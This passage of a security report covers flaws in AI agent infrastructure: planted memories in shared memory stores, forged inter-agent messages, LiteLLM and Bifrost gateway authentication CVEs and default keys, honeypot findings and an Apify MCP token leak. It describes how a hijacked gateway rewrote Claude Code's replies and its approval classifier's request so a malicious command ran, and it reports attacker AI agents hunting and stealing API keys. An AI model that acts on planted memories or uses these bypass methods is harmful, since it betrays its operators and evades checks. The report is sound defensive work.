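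The visitor needed access to the memory store only once, because the sentence will load in every session until someone removes it. Upgrading to version 2.4.1 keeps the visitor out but does not remove the sentence, so anyone who has run an open server should also read through its core memories. Nocturne's dashboard shows the changes an agent has made and lets the owner undo them, but a stranger with full access to the server might have approved a planted change before the owner saw it.

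In mcp-memory-service, a planted memory usually has to match a later search before it affects the agent. An attacker could improve the odds by writing about a subject that is likely to come up. The project also has scripts that load up to 14 memories when a session begins. According to the changelog, the scripts first reserve up to three places for memories related to the current code project, then give about 60% of the rest to recent memories. A newly planted memory could get one of the places for recent memories without matching a search.

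Agents that communicate through a shared store can also receive forged messages. One user described on PyPI runs a cluster of five agents with OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, and a separate agent on a local machine. To send the local agent a message, a cluster agent saves a memory with a special tag, and the local agent treats any memory with that tag as a message from the cluster. The tag doesn't prove who wrote the memory. People who upload a document can choose its tags, so on a server with open document routes, a stranger could have forged a message. Nothing indicates that this user's server was exposed. The server can also label memories with the name of the agent that wrote them, but it takes the name from a header that the client fills in, so the name is unverified, like a user_id in mem0.

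An attacker can write false memories directly to an open store. Without that access, the attacker would have to get the agent to save them, for example by hiding an instruction in a web page the agent reads.

The public records for these flaws show that strangers could write to the stores, but not how often an agent would act on what they wrote. The six-step demonstration stopped after planting a document in the database, and no agent read it. Whether an agent would act on such a document depends on the model, its instructions and the tools it can use. Nocturne's recommended instructions probably make an attack more likely to succeed, because they discourage the model from treating a memory as text that someone else might have written.

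## LiteLLM: how requests got past the gateway's key check

A false memory affects an agent only if the model acts on it, but an intruder who controls an LLM gateway can rewrite the model's replies before the agent receives them. LiteLLM, a gateway maintained by BerriAI, gives applications a single interface to more than 100 model providers. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that LiteLLM is present in about a third of cloud environments, based on data from the security company Wiz.

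In 2026, researchers found more than a dozen flaws in LiteLLM's access checks and in the functions they protect. Some let people in without a valid key. Others let people with an ordinary key become administrators or run their own code on the server.

### What the gateway holds

Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* lists what an intruder could take from the server. The server's settings contain the master key, the database login and a "salt key" that decrypts credentials in the database. Provider keys are stored either in the settings as plain text or in the database encrypted, so an intruder with the database and the salt key can read them all. If the gateway also connects agents to MCP servers, it holds OAuth tokens and API keys for those services. Prompts and replies also pass through the gateway, often with source code, customer data and passwords that people paste in.

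Obsidian's researchers also showed how an intruder could use the gateway to attack an agent. They set up Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to send its requests through a LiteLLM server they had taken over. On that server they installed a callback, an extension that LiteLLM runs on every request and doesn't show in its dashboard. When a developer typed "hello", the callback replaced the model's reply with a command to run on the developer's computer. Claude Code was in a mode where a classifier approves commands instead of the developer. The callback also edited the request to the classifier, which went through the same gateway, to make the command look permitted. Claude Code then ran the command, which gave the researchers remote control of the computer.

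### Two readings of one path

Before LiteLLM carries out a request, it identifies the requested route, looks up the caller's key and checks whether the key's owner may use that route. Researchers found flaws in each step.

CVE-2026-49468 affected the first step. LiteLLM's access check and its router read the path from different places, so a caller could get approval for one route and reach another. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-388* (2026), the check took the path from a full URL that Starlette, the toolkit underneath FastAPI, reconstructs for each request. Starlette builds part of that URL from the Host header, where the client names the site it wants to reach. The client can write anything in this header, and the router didn't depend on it.

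An attacker can request an administrator-only route with a malformed Host header. When Starlette joins the header to the path, the result can look like the address of a different route. If LiteLLM leaves that route open, as it does with a login page, the check lets the request through without a key. The router still uses the original path and runs the administrator-only function.

According to OSV, most deployments are not affected, because many operators put another layer in front of LiteLLM that validates or normalizes the Host header. Examples are a content delivery network such as Cloudflare, a load balancer that chooses a server by host name, and a reverse proxy (a server that forwards requests to LiteLLM) with a list of accepted host names. The malformed header then never reaches LiteLLM. A reverse proxy that forwards any Host header unchanged would not help, so operators need to check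 how theirs is set up. OSV gives no figures for how many deployments have a suitable layer.

The flaw scores 9.5 under CVSS 4.0. Version 1.84.0 fixes it without any change to the settings.

### Looking up the wrong person

LiteLLM can accept JWTs from a company's login system instead of virtual keys. Each JWT starts with a header that names the signing algorithm. When a user presented a JWT, LiteLLM looked up the user's identity through the login system and cached the result for later requests.

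In *Security Update*, LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, and chief technology officer, Jaffer, explain how this led to CVE-2026-35030. The gateway stored each answer under only the first 20 characters of the token. Those characters come from the token's header, so they are the same in all tokens that use the same signing algorithm.

Suppose an administrator logs in and LiteLLM caches her details. If an attacker then sends a forged token that starts with the same 20 characters as hers, LiteLLM finds her entry and gives the attacker her identity and permissions. The rest of the token, including the signature, makes no difference. LiteLLM could also have mixed up two honest users of the same login system.

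Version 1.83.0 caches each result under a hash of the whole token. JWT login is off by default, so most servers were not affected. For operators who can't upgrade, GCVE's *GHSA-JJHC-V7C2-5HH6* (2026) suggests turning JWT login off or setting the cache lifetime to zero.

### A database command in place of a key

LiteLLM looks up ordinary keys in its own database, and CVE-2026-42208 was a SQL injection flaw in that lookup. If a program builds a SQL database query by pasting in text from a request, an attacker can write text that the database reads as part of the command. The usual remedy is to send the text separately from the command, so that the database treats it only as a value to search for. The attacker didn't need a valid key because the harmful text went in the Authorization header in place of the key.

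In a second *Security Update*, Dholakia and Jaffer report that such a header could reach the faulty query "under certain conditions", which they don't list. LiteLLM normally hashes a key before looking it up, as STAR Labs' *Race Against The Patch* (2026) shows for version 1.82.3. A hash contains only letters and digits and can't contain a command, so the faulty query presumably received the unhashed text.

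The damage depended on what the database contained and what LiteLLM's database account had permission to do. Encrypted provider keys would be of little use to an attacker without the salt key. Passwords were less safe because, until version 1.83.0, LiteLLM stored them as unsalted SHA-256 hashes, which are fairly easy to crack, and in some cases as plain text. In those versions, the login route also accepted the hash in place of the password, so an attacker who used the SQL flaw to copy a hash could probably have logged in with it.

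Anyone with a valid key could get the password hashes more easily, because several routes returned them. Version 1.83.0 removed the hashes from responses and switched to scrypt, a slower method that adds random data to each password before hashing it.

The SQL flaw affects versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. LiteLLM advises operators whose gateway was reachable from an untrusted network to search the database's query history for signs of an attack.

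### When a failed check still produced an identity

LiteLLM's MCP endpoint has its own authentication code, separate from the main key check, because it has to accept both LiteLLM keys and OAuth tokens from services such as GitHub or Atlassian. LiteLLM forwards each OAuth token to the MCP server of the service that issued it, which seems to conflict with MCP's rule that a server must not pass a client's token on to another service. Because the endpoint accepts OAuth tokens, LiteLLM can't reject a token just because it isn't a LiteLLM key.

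In CVE-2026-59822, the endpoint first checked whether the token was a valid LiteLLM key. If the check failed with a 401 or 403, the code caught the error and treated the token as one meant for another service. It then created an empty identity, with no user, team or role, and let the request continue. The code didn't check whether the token came from another service, so any made-up string worked. A caller with a made-up token therefore had more access than a caller with no token, whose request would not have taken this path.

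The empty identity had few permissions of its own, but LiteLLM's allow_all_keys setting makes an MCP server available to every key holder, and LiteLLM treated the empty identity as one. An attacker could therefore run any tool on a server with this setting. Shriki notes that LiteLLM's documentation recommends the setting for internal knowledge bases, calendars and other low-risk tools. If an operator had also used it for a database or a GitHub account, the attacker could query the database or read private code.

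LiteLLM could have avoided the problem by determining which type of token a request should carry before checking the token. If the requested MCP server uses GitHub logins, LiteLLM can forward the token, and GitHub will reject it if it is invalid. For every other MCP server, LiteLLM should reject the request if the key check fails.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026) lists version 1.84.0 as the fix and rates the flaw 8.8 under CVSS 4.0 and 8.2 under CVSS 3.x. Attackers have exploited it, and CISA lists it in its KEV catalog.

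CVE-2026-12773 almost certainly describes the same fault. The original report, Eric-c's *litellm <= 1.59.8 Improper Authentication (CWE-287)* (2026), names the same source file, two error codes and empty identity. It also describes an attack on an MCP server with allow_all_keys turned on. Eric-c submitted it to VulDB, a vulnerability database, in April, and VulDB accepted it in June, less than three weeks before the other record appeared.

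The two records differ on which versions are safe. Eric-c lists versions up to 1.59.8, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-12773* recommends upgrading to 1.81.16. If the fault is the same, versions from 1.81.16 until just before 1.84.0 are still vulnerable, and an operator who followed Red Hat's advice may have installed one of them. 1.84.0 is the safer choice.

STAR Labs, a security research company, found another fallback in the main key check. Operators can set LiteLLM to keep accepting requests when its database is unavailable, so that an outage doesn't stop every agent in the company. This setting is off by default. When it was on in version 1.82.3, any request that arrived during an outage got the identity of the default administrator, even if its key was made up. An attacker could cause the outage by sending a flood of false keys, because the gateway looked up every unknown key in the database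 and by default had only ten connections for doing so. LiteLLM has since fixed the flaw.

LiteLLM also gave every caller administrator access if the operator had not configured authentication. According to Shriki, this behavior has no CVE number, and LiteLLM fixed it together with CVE-2026-59821, a flaw in its code-running feature.

### How ordinary users became administrators

LiteLLM gives each user a role. An ordinary user, or internal_user, can call models and manage their own keys, while a proxy_admin can use every route. LiteLLM first checks whether the caller's role permits the requested route. The route's handler is then supposed to check whether the caller may take the specific action.

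An individual key can also have a list of allowed routes. The list is meant to restrict the key, for example so that a chatbot's key can only call models. One LiteLLM check rejected any route that wasn't on the list, as intended. But another check ran when the user's role did not permit a route, and it accepted the route if it was on the list. The list could therefore give a key access to routes that the user's role did not permit.

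Ordinary users, as well as administrators, could write the list, because they can create keys for themselves and LiteLLM checked only that the new key belonged to the person creating it. Under this flaw, CVE-2026-47101, an ordinary user could create a key that listed every route and use it to reach the administrators' routes.

One of those routes updates a user's record. Its handler checked that callers were changing their own record but not which fields they changed. The user's role is one of those fields, so users could make themselves administrators (CVE-2026-47102). People who administered a single organization within LiteLLM didn't need the first flaw, because their role already permitted the route. STAR Labs points out that the route for creating a user had a check against assigning an administrator's role, but the developers had not added it to the update route.

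LiteLLM needed several attempts to fix the route lists because several functions could write to them. STAR Labs studied a related list, which controls access to routes that forward requests to other services. LiteLLM checked this list in its normal place in a request, but not when a user put it in the key's free-form metadata. An entry for one path also permitted every path beneath it. Both problems remained in versions 1.83.7 and 1.83.10.

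Obsidian says version 1.83.14 contains the last fixes for the three flaws it found. Daily Security Review's *Obsidian Finds CVSS 9.9 Attack Chain in LiteLLM AI Gateway* describes versions 1.83.7 to 1.83.13 as fully exposed, even though they fix CVE-2026-42271, a separate command-injection flaw. That overstates the risk for versions 1.83.10 to 1.83.13, because 1.83.10 stopped users from changing their own role. Obsidian dates the release of 1.83.14 to April 25, but The Hacker News (2026) reports that GitHub lists it as May 2.

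### From administrator to code on the server

Administrators can write Python guardrails, which are checks that LiteLLM applies to prompts and replies. LiteLLM tried to confine this code so that it couldn't control the server. CVE-2026-40217 covers two ways the code could escape that confinement.

The page for testing a guardrail rejected code containing forbidden terms. The security company X41 D-Sec showed that code could get around this filter by altering itself while running. The routes for saving a guardrail had no such filter and left Python's built-in functions available, including the one that loads other modules, so code submitted through them could run operating system commands without a workaround.

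Before version 1.82.0, LiteLLM's guardrail routes did not check whether a user was an administrator, so an ordinary user could create a key with extra routes, as in CVE-2026-47101, and use it to run code on the server. Version 1.82.0 added the role check, and version 1.83.10 replaced the list of forbidden terms with RestrictedPython, a tool that limits what Python code can do.

Wiz also found CVE-2026-59821, which involves the same guardrail feature. Exploiting it requires administrator access and lets the attacker run code as root, the account with full control of a Linux system. Shriki reports that LiteLLM has patched this flaw too.

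Administrators can still run code by registering an MCP server that uses stdio, which LiteLLM starts as a program on its own machine. LiteLLM allows only certain programs, but these include Python and others that can run whatever code an administrator supplies. According to a comment in the source code, LiteLLM's developers accept this risk because the routes involved require an administrator's role. Obsidian showed that the method still worked in version 1.88.0 and describes it as a trade-off, not a bug.

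Shriki describes a similar decision about pass-through routes, which forward requests to any address an administrator chooses. An administrator can use them to reach a cloud machine's metadata service and steal the machine's credentials. LiteLLM doesn't consider this a vulnerability and has not changed it. Operators should therefore assume that anyone who becomes an administrator controls the machine and often has access to the cloud account it runs in.

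CVE-2026-136535, a later flaw in the code that starts stdio servers, also lets a logged-in attacker run commands. Torres (2026) reports in *3 flaws exploited* that VulnCheck listed it as exploited on November 26.

### What the October and December reports added

In October 2026, the security company Check Point published details of two LiteLLM flaws. One of them, CVE-2026-35029, was already public. The route for changing the gateway's settings did not check the caller's role, so any user could change them. Woollacott (2026) notes in *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* that this included users with read-only access.

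OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2597* (2026) describes three ways to exploit CVE-2026-35029. An attacker could overwrite the administrator's user name and password, make LiteLLM load the attacker's Python code, or read files by setting the dashboard's logo to another file's path and then downloading the "logo". This one missing check therefore let ordinary users do most of what Obsidian's three flaws allowed.

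CVE-2026-59823 was the less familiar of the two. A user who can redirect the gateway's model requests to their own server also receives the provider's key, without having to break into the database or read the settings. mem0's configuration route had a similar weakness because it let any key holder change the model provider's address.

Palmer (2026), in *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool*, reports that versions 1.83.9 and later fix both flaws. LiteLLM's own notice lists 1.83.0 as the version that fixes CVE-2026-35029, so 1.83.9 is probably the first to fix both.

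SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-84377* describes a later flaw that still allowed keys to be redirected after an upgrade to 1.83.9. LiteLLM checked requests for attempts to change the destination, but it missed values in nested fields, in paths and in some form data. Any user with a valid login could exploit this.

The newest flaw, CVE-2026-145672, appeared on December 6 and lets anyone read files on the server without a key. OffSeq's *Threat Radar* (2026) lists a severity score of 10, the maximum, and no known exploitation as of that day. The score is plausible for a gateway, because an attacker who read a file containing the master key would gain administrator access.

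### Conditions and fixed versions

| Flaw | What an attacker needed | Affected versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-35030 | JWT login turned on and a real user's details in the cache | Before 1.83.0 | 1.83.0 |
| CVE-2026-42208 | Network access and some unspecified conditions | 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 | 1.83.7 |
| CVE-2026-49468 | No layer in front that validates the Host header | Before 1.84.0 | 1.84.0 |
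| CVE-2026-59822 and CVE-2026-12773 | An MCP server with allow_all_keys turned on | Before 1.84.0 (Red Hat: before 1.81.16) | 1.84.0 |
| CVE-2026-47101 | An ordinary user's key | Before 1.83.14 | 1.83.14 |
| CVE-2026-47102 | An organization administrator's account, or CVE-2026-47101 | Before 1.83.10 | 1.83.10 |
| CVE-2026-40217 | Before 1.82.0, CVE-2026-47101; afterwards, administrator access | Before 1.83.10 | 1.83.10 |
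| CVE-2026-59821 | Administrator access | Before the patch | Patched |
| CVE-2026-35029 | Any valid key | Before 1.83.0 | 1.83.0 |
| CVE-2026-59823 | Any account | Before 1.83.9 | 1.83.9 |
| CVE-2026-84377 | Any valid login | Before 1.88.6, and later branches before 1.96.2 | 1.88.6 and 1.96.2 |
| CVE-2026-145672 | Network access | Before 1.103.10, and 1.104 to 1.106 before their own fixes | 1.103.10, 1.104.8, 1.105.6 and 1.106.5 |

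An operator who installs one of the four releases in the last row should also get the earlier fixes. Version 1.107.0 is unsafe because an attacker published a malicious release under that number.

### Audit, bug bounty and a leaked key

After an attack on its software supply chain in March 2026, LiteLLM hired the security company Veria Labs to audit the gateway. The audit uncovered the JWT flaw. LiteLLM also started a bug bounty program, which offered outside researchers $1,500 to $3,000 for critical flaws, such as a supply chain compromise, and $500 to $1,500 for unauthenticated access to protected data. The SQL injection report came through this program, and LiteLLM released the fix before announcing the flaw.

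At first, the program paid only for supply-chain flaws and attacks that worked without a key. It would have paid nothing for a flaw that let an ordinary user become an administrator, although LiteLLM said it planned to expand the program.

LiteLLM handled reports unevenly. Obsidian reported its three flaws on February 19, and LiteLLM merged a first guardrail repair five days later. But Obsidian was still waiting for a reply on April 1. LiteLLM made most of the remaining repairs in April. Obsidian then asked for CVE numbers in May, got no answer and asked VulnCheck for the two that were missing. In its notice about the audit, LiteLLM promises to respond within five business days to reports sent through GitHub.

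STAR Labs researchers preparing attacks for Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest, had to keep starting again because LiteLLM's developers kept fixing the flaws they planned to use.

The malicious release came from a leaked key, not a flaw in the gateway. Wang (2026) explains in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that on May 27 someone at the company put a configuration file in a public code repository. The file contained the master key for a server running the LiteLLM Agent Platform, a separate tool for managing agents. The company removed the file and noted that the key had to be revoked, but nobody revoked it.

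On October 10, an attacker used the key to enter that server and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization. The token gave the attacker control of all the company's repositories. On October 21, the attacker published version 1.107.0, which LiteLLM removed from the public registries in less than three hours. The attacker had also searched the company's other internal systems for credentials, mainly API tokens for model providers.

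## Default keys and open admin interfaces: LiteLLM and Bifrost on the public internet

Intruders could enter some LiteLLM gateways without exploiting a flaw in the key check, because the operators had kept the example master key from the setup guide or had never set one. In February 2026, the security company Wiz checked 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet and found that 294 (9.6%) had this problem. Wiz published the result in September, after presenting the research at the hacking conference DEF CON.

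### What Wiz counted

Wiz found the gateways through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected servers and devices, and then looked for those that accepted "sk-1234", the master key in LiteLLM's guide. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin* (2026) reports that 191 of the 294 gateways that accepted it had no master key and would have accepted any string. The other 103 still had the key from the guide.

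A second scan in August found more than 85,000 instances, but Wiz believes most are test systems or honeypots, decoy servers that researchers set up to record attacks. The two counts therefore can't be compared, and there is no current figure. Decoys may also have inflated the percentage in the February sample, because a decoy that imitates a careless operator accepts the example key on purpose.

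The scan could reach only gateways exposed to the internet, so the figure can't be applied to private networks. The proportion there could be lower, because a company that keeps its gateway private may also be careful with its keys, or higher, because operators may see less need for a key when outsiders can't connect. The example key is still a risk on a private network, since any employee or any intruder who has broken into another machine can look it up.

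The percentage also doesn't show what the 294 gateways held. They could include a student's experiment with no provider keys and a gateway that carries all of a company's model traffic.

Shriki adds that hundreds of gateways on the internet were open to CVE-2026-59822, which let made-up tokens through at the MCP endpoint. Their operators needed to upgrade. Operators with the example key could change it without upgrading, but they needed to change it themselves because an upgrade would not replace it.

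### A password that anyone can look up

An example master key in a gateway's guide lets a beginner copy the commands and see the software work. But everyone who keeps that key has the same administrator password, which an attacker can learn by reading the guide once. A longer example key would be no safer, because the attacker copies the key instead of guessing it.

The Hacker News reports that the example key sk-1234 was still in LiteLLM's guide on September 9, with a comment below it advising operators to choose a long, random key before using the gateway. The gateway works normally with the example key, so an operator who forgets the comment gets no later reminder. Some operators may never see the comment. According to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise*, Wiz found that LiteLLM still shipped with sk-1234 as the master key when installed with Docker Compose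 or pip.

Replacing the example key with another obvious value doesn't help much. Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* lists other placeholders that attackers tried, including "sk-admin" and "sk-litellm-master-key".

### Why a missing key made everyone an administrator

LiteLLM's master key is the administrator's credential, and setting it also turns on authentication. Before version 1.82.0, a gateway that started without one gave every caller the administrator's role, `proxy_admin`.

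Giving every caller full access is convenient for a developer trying out LiteLLM on a laptop. Somebody has to add models and create keys, and without credentials the gateway can't tell that person from anyone else. Letting anonymous callers use models and nothing more would also solve the problem. A stranger could then have run up the firm's bill but not changed the gateway's settings or read its provider keys.

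LiteLLM does not treat the resulting attacks as vulnerabilities. Its security policy lists attacks that depend on a setup mistake, such as leaving the master key unset, as "explicitly not in scope". That is reasonable when an operator deliberately turns off a check, but harder to defend when the weak key comes from LiteLLM's own guide.

The same assumption explains why Wiz and LiteLLM disagree about CVE-2026-59821, the guardrail flaw that lets an administrator run code on the server. Wiz describes it as code execution with root permissions, while LiteLLM rates it 2.1 out of 10 because the attacker needs a highly privileged account. The low score makes sense if the master key is secret, but any stranger can get administrator access to a gateway that uses the example key.

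### Bifrost's open management interface

Bifrost, another open-source gateway, connects applications to more than 20 model providers. Administrators change its settings through a management API, which has authentication off by default. The Hacker News' *Critical Bifrost AI Gateway Flaw Lets Attackers Run Commands Without Credentials* (2026) explains how this default led to CVE-2026-90898, which has a severity score of 9.8.

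Like LiteLLM, Bifrost starts stdio MCP servers as programs on its own machine. An administrator registers such a server by supplying the command that starts it. Bifrost ran this command immediately, before exchanging any MCP messages with the new program. With authentication off, a stranger could register any command as a "server". The command ran with the gateway's permissions, so it could access the provider keys that Bifrost stores.

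In LiteLLM, only administrators are supposed to reach this feature, but Bifrost's default configuration let callers reach it without proving they were administrators.

The danger depends on how the operator installs Bifrost. By default, the standalone program accepts management requests only from the same machine. The official Docker image listens on 0.0.0.0, so other machines can reach the management API if the operator publishes the container's port.

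Version 2.1.0 returns a 403 when someone who has not logged in tries to register a stdio server. The Hacker News doesn't mention a change to the default, so operators should still check that management authentication is on after upgrading. Those who can't upgrade should turn it on, choose strong credentials and keep the management API off untrusted networks.

An operator could easily have stopped upgrading at version 2.0.0, one release too early. That version fixed CVE-2026-86242, which let an attacker without a login make Bifrost download a plugin from a web address and, on builds that support custom plugins, run it. The official Docker image doesn't support custom plugins, so there the attacker could only make Bifrost send requests to any address they chose. Both flaws came from the missing login, but version 2.0.0 fixed only the plugin flaw, and versions 1.6.0 to 1.6.11 are vulnerable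 to both.

Researchers at the security company JFrog found both flaws. If a Bifrost server ran with authentication off and its management API exposed, they advise operators to assume it has been compromised and to replace its virtual and provider keys.

### What an intruder gains

Suppose the firm with the office assistant has put its LiteLLM gateway on the internet and kept the default key, sk-1234. A stranger who tries it can create a virtual key and use paid models at the firm's expense, which security researchers call LLMjacking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports that such attacks have cost victims hundreds of thousands in fraudulent cloud bills. It covers stolen cloud and model credentials in general, not only those taken from gateways.

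Even a stranger with no use for the models could resell access to them. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) refers to a market in steeply discounted access to American models, supplied by stolen keys and accounts registered in bulk.

The firm can stop the misuse by changing the master key and deleting the new virtual key, as long as the stranger goes through the gateway. These steps don't stop a stranger who has stolen the provider's key, because those calls go straight to the provider and bypass the gateway's logs and budgets.

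With administrator access, the stranger could also use any tools that the firm has connected to the gateway.

The machine running LiteLLM usually has credentials for the firm's cloud account, and a LiteLLM administrator can read them through a pass-through route to the cloud metadata service. Amazon's newer version of that service, IMDSv2, blocks many simple forms of server-side request forgery by requiring special headers in each request. But LiteLLM can forward those headers, and Wiz used this to obtain the credentials in its tests. In September, The Hacker News knew of no report that anyone had taken credentials this way from a real gateway.

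The table shows what each secret opens and whether shutting down the gateway would stop a thief from using it.

| Secret | What it opens | Does it still work after a shutdown? |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual key | The models and tools that the key may use | No |
| Master key | All the administrator's functions, including creating keys | No |
| Provider key | The firm's account with the model provider | Yes, until the firm revokes it |
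| Database login | Records of models, users and virtual keys | Yes, if the thief can reach the database |
| Salt key | Encrypted provider keys in the database | Yes, for any copy the thief has already made |
| Tokens for connected tools | Services such as GitHub or Slack | Yes, until they expire or the firm revokes them |
| Cloud credentials | Whatever the machine may use in the cloud account | Yes, until they expire or the firm blocks them |

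### Scanning

Most visitors to an exposed gateway only check what is there. In late October 2026, Lenhard's company, Vectoral, put 14 decoys online that looked like carelessly unsecured installations of LiteLLM and two programs for running models, vLLM and Ollama. In four weeks the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses, and the first malicious request arrived within five hours.

About three quarters of the requests were for information such as the software version or the list of available models. Only about 6% of the addresses sent a request to generate text. Requests for a model list show that an open gateway will soon be noticed, but they don't show what the sender intends, since a criminal and a researcher counting open servers would both send one.

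### Attempted attacks on decoys

Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs a network of decoys called MadPot. 林 (2026), in *AWS誘捕系統實測 AI Agent不到13分鐘狂飆94項入侵指令*, reports that attempts to exploit flaws in AI software rose from about 689,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third. The median time before such an attack reached a new decoy fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026, and the fastest took 87 seconds. These figures cover all kinds of AI software, so they don't show how much of the increase involved gateways.

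Zenity Labs recorded about 3,900 requests from 73 IP addresses to LiteLLM's administrator routes. Some senders used no key or placeholder keys. Others tried to exploit CVE-2026-35029, the flaw that let an attacker read a secret file by setting it as the dashboard's logo.

Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* describes an attack on the feature that checks whether the gateway can reach a model provider. The attacker enters their own server as the provider's address and enters the name of one of the gateway's secret settings as the key. LiteLLM replaces the name with the secret and sends it to the attacker's server. When Zenity Labs tested the captured request, it worked if the gateway had no master key or still used the example one.

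Wiz ran decoys of LiteLLM and other AI software for 90 days. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes intruders who used sk-1234 to ask a model for its name. The answer reveals which provider is behind the gateway, which lets the intruder decide whether to steal the key, use the models or move on. In the same sessions, the intruders searched the running program's memory for the master key, because it was not in any file on the machine. They had to know LiteLLM's code well enough to ask for the right variable.

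Attackers also used CVE-2026-42271, a command-injection flaw in the feature that tests a new MCP server before an administrator saves it. The script they submitted installed a cryptocurrency miner and then responded as a working MCP server would, so the test appeared to succeed.

Wiz also reports exploitation of CVE-2026-59822 on its decoys, based on requests with one-character tokens. The request it published is for the gateway's list of models, not the MCP endpoint where the flaw lies. The sender may have been looking for gateways with no master key, which also accept any token. CISA had added CVE-2026-59822 to its KEV catalog by September 9, which separately confirms that attackers have used the flaw. The listing doesn't show how many servers they entered or what they took.

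Another AWS decoy posed as an MCP server with a tool that returned fake cloud credentials. One attacker's AI agent chose this tool within 348 milliseconds of reading the tool descriptions, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes*. Within ten seconds the agent had tested the credentials and opened a second connection to the machine. It then listed storage and user accounts and set up scheduled jobs to keep its access, taking 94 actions in 12.7 minutes. 林 adds that it tried to get API keys for Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running models, and tried five ways of copying out the test data.

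### AI agents that search for gateways

Amazon's most detailed evidence came from some of its MadPot decoys, which posed as language model servers from October 3 to November 5, 2026. Criminals mistook them for real servers they could use for free, and their AI agents began using them as their own models. An agent has to send its model the context for each decision, so Amazon received the agents' instructions, records of tool use and logged findings. Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026) summarizes what Amazon published on November 13.

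One group of agents searched for exposed AI software, extracted the provider keys, tested them and pooled the ones that worked. The targets included LiteLLM, One API and three other gateways or key resellers, as well as programs for building AI applications, such as Dify and Langflow. The agents found them through sources including internet scanning services, certificate logs, code repositories and Telegram channels.

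Many of their methods required no software flaw. They looked for installations that nobody had finished setting up, management pages without a login, and default administrator credentials, including LiteLLM's example key. They also exploited known flaws in some products and used server-side request forgery to reach cloud metadata services.

The agents graded a lead as level 1, a key that worked in a test call as level 2, and readable data or a balance they could spend as level 3. They gave little value to keys that had been public for more than 30 days, presumably because the owners had revoked them or other thieves had used up the balances.

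The agents ran on ARTEX, an open-source program for automated penetration testing (simulated attacks that look for weaknesses). The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) says that ARTEX's developer released it in July 2026 and withdrew it on October 8 after reports of misuse, but copies still circulate. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet.

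Amazon's records describe work against "hundreds of targets", and Amazon says the models behind the search ran on stolen keys, so the agents almost certainly stole working keys. However, the records came from the attackers' side, and an agent can misjudge or overstate its success. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* notes that little is known about the effect on victims. The published accounts also don't show how many of the keys came from LiteLLM gateways or how many of those gateways used the example key.

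### Confirmed break-ins

Microsoft's security researchers (2026) documented the clearest case of theft from a real gateway, an intrusion into a company's LiteLLM server. They concluded with high confidence that the attackers entered through the exposed gateway, probably by combining two flaws. CVE-2026-42271 lets a logged-in user run commands, and CVE-2026-48710, a flaw in how Starlette handles the Host header, lets an attacker bypass the login. On a gateway with the example key, the attackers could have logged in with that key and would not have needed the second flaw.

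The attackers' code first searched the gateway's settings for the master key, provider keys, passwords and the database login, and sent what it found to a server they controlled. The attackers then installed a cryptocurrency miner and removed scheduled jobs that belonged to rival miners.

Next, the attackers used the stolen database login to copy LiteLLM's records of models and virtual keys. They also added their own SSH key to an account on the server so they could return without going through LiteLLM. Upgrading LiteLLM would not have removed this key. Microsoft doesn't report whether the attackers used or sold the stolen provider keys.

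In a second case, attackers hijacked an AWS server named "LiteLLM-Proxy", which had permission to use Amazon Bedrock. The security company Darktrace saw it contacting cryptocurrency mining systems on June 12, and SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026) describes the abuse as ordinary. The intrusion may have been unrelated to LiteLLM's authentication. Expert Insights' *Amazon Bedrock AI Gateway Compromised By Cryptomining Malware* (2026) calls the machine an exposed cloud server, and attackers can enter such a server through any service it offers to the internet.

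Wiz says outside researchers have linked the ransomware group Qilin to the two flaws in Microsoft's case, but it names no victims. Neither Wiz's decoy report nor Microsoft's case includes an attack through CVE-2026-42208, the SQL injection flaw.

No attacks on Bifrost had been publicly reported when The Hacker News covered its two flaws on September 22, and neither flaw was in the KEV catalog.

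## Apify's actor server: an API token sent to the wrong host

CVE-2026-50143 is a flaw in Apify's MCP server. If an agent inspected or ran an Actor that an attacker had published, the server could send the user's API token to the attacker. The victim's server made the connection, whereas intruders had to reach a LiteLLM or Bifrost gateway before they could misuse it.

### Tools published by strangers

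Apify is a cloud platform for collecting data from websites and automating other work on the web. Developers publish programs called Actors in its online store, and users run them through their own accounts. Apify's MCP server is an actor server that agents use to find and run these programs. According to Apify's guide to the server, an agent can search the store, read which inputs an Actor needs and run it by name, even if the user has never set up that Actor.

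Suppose the employee asks the office assistant to compare Harlow's prices with those of other shops. The assistant has no tool for reading shop websites, so it searches the store, finds an Actor that collects prices and runs it. The employee may never learn who published the Actor.

Running an Actor can cost money and produces data, so Apify has to know whose account to use. People who use the hosted actor server can log in through OAuth or supply an API token. Those who run the server on their own machine put the token in the server's settings.

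Apify tries to keep this token away from publishers. Some Actors stay available to answer HTTP requests, and some of these are MCP servers with their own tools. A user's request to such an Actor carries the token, but Apify's *Server Actors* explains that the platform removes it before passing the request to the Actor's code. When an Actor runs in a user's account, it normally gets a separate token with limited access, according to Apify's *Permissions*. If an Actor needs access to the whole account, the user must approve it in Apify's web console, and an agent can't give that approval through the API. The actor server leaves out Actors that need this access.

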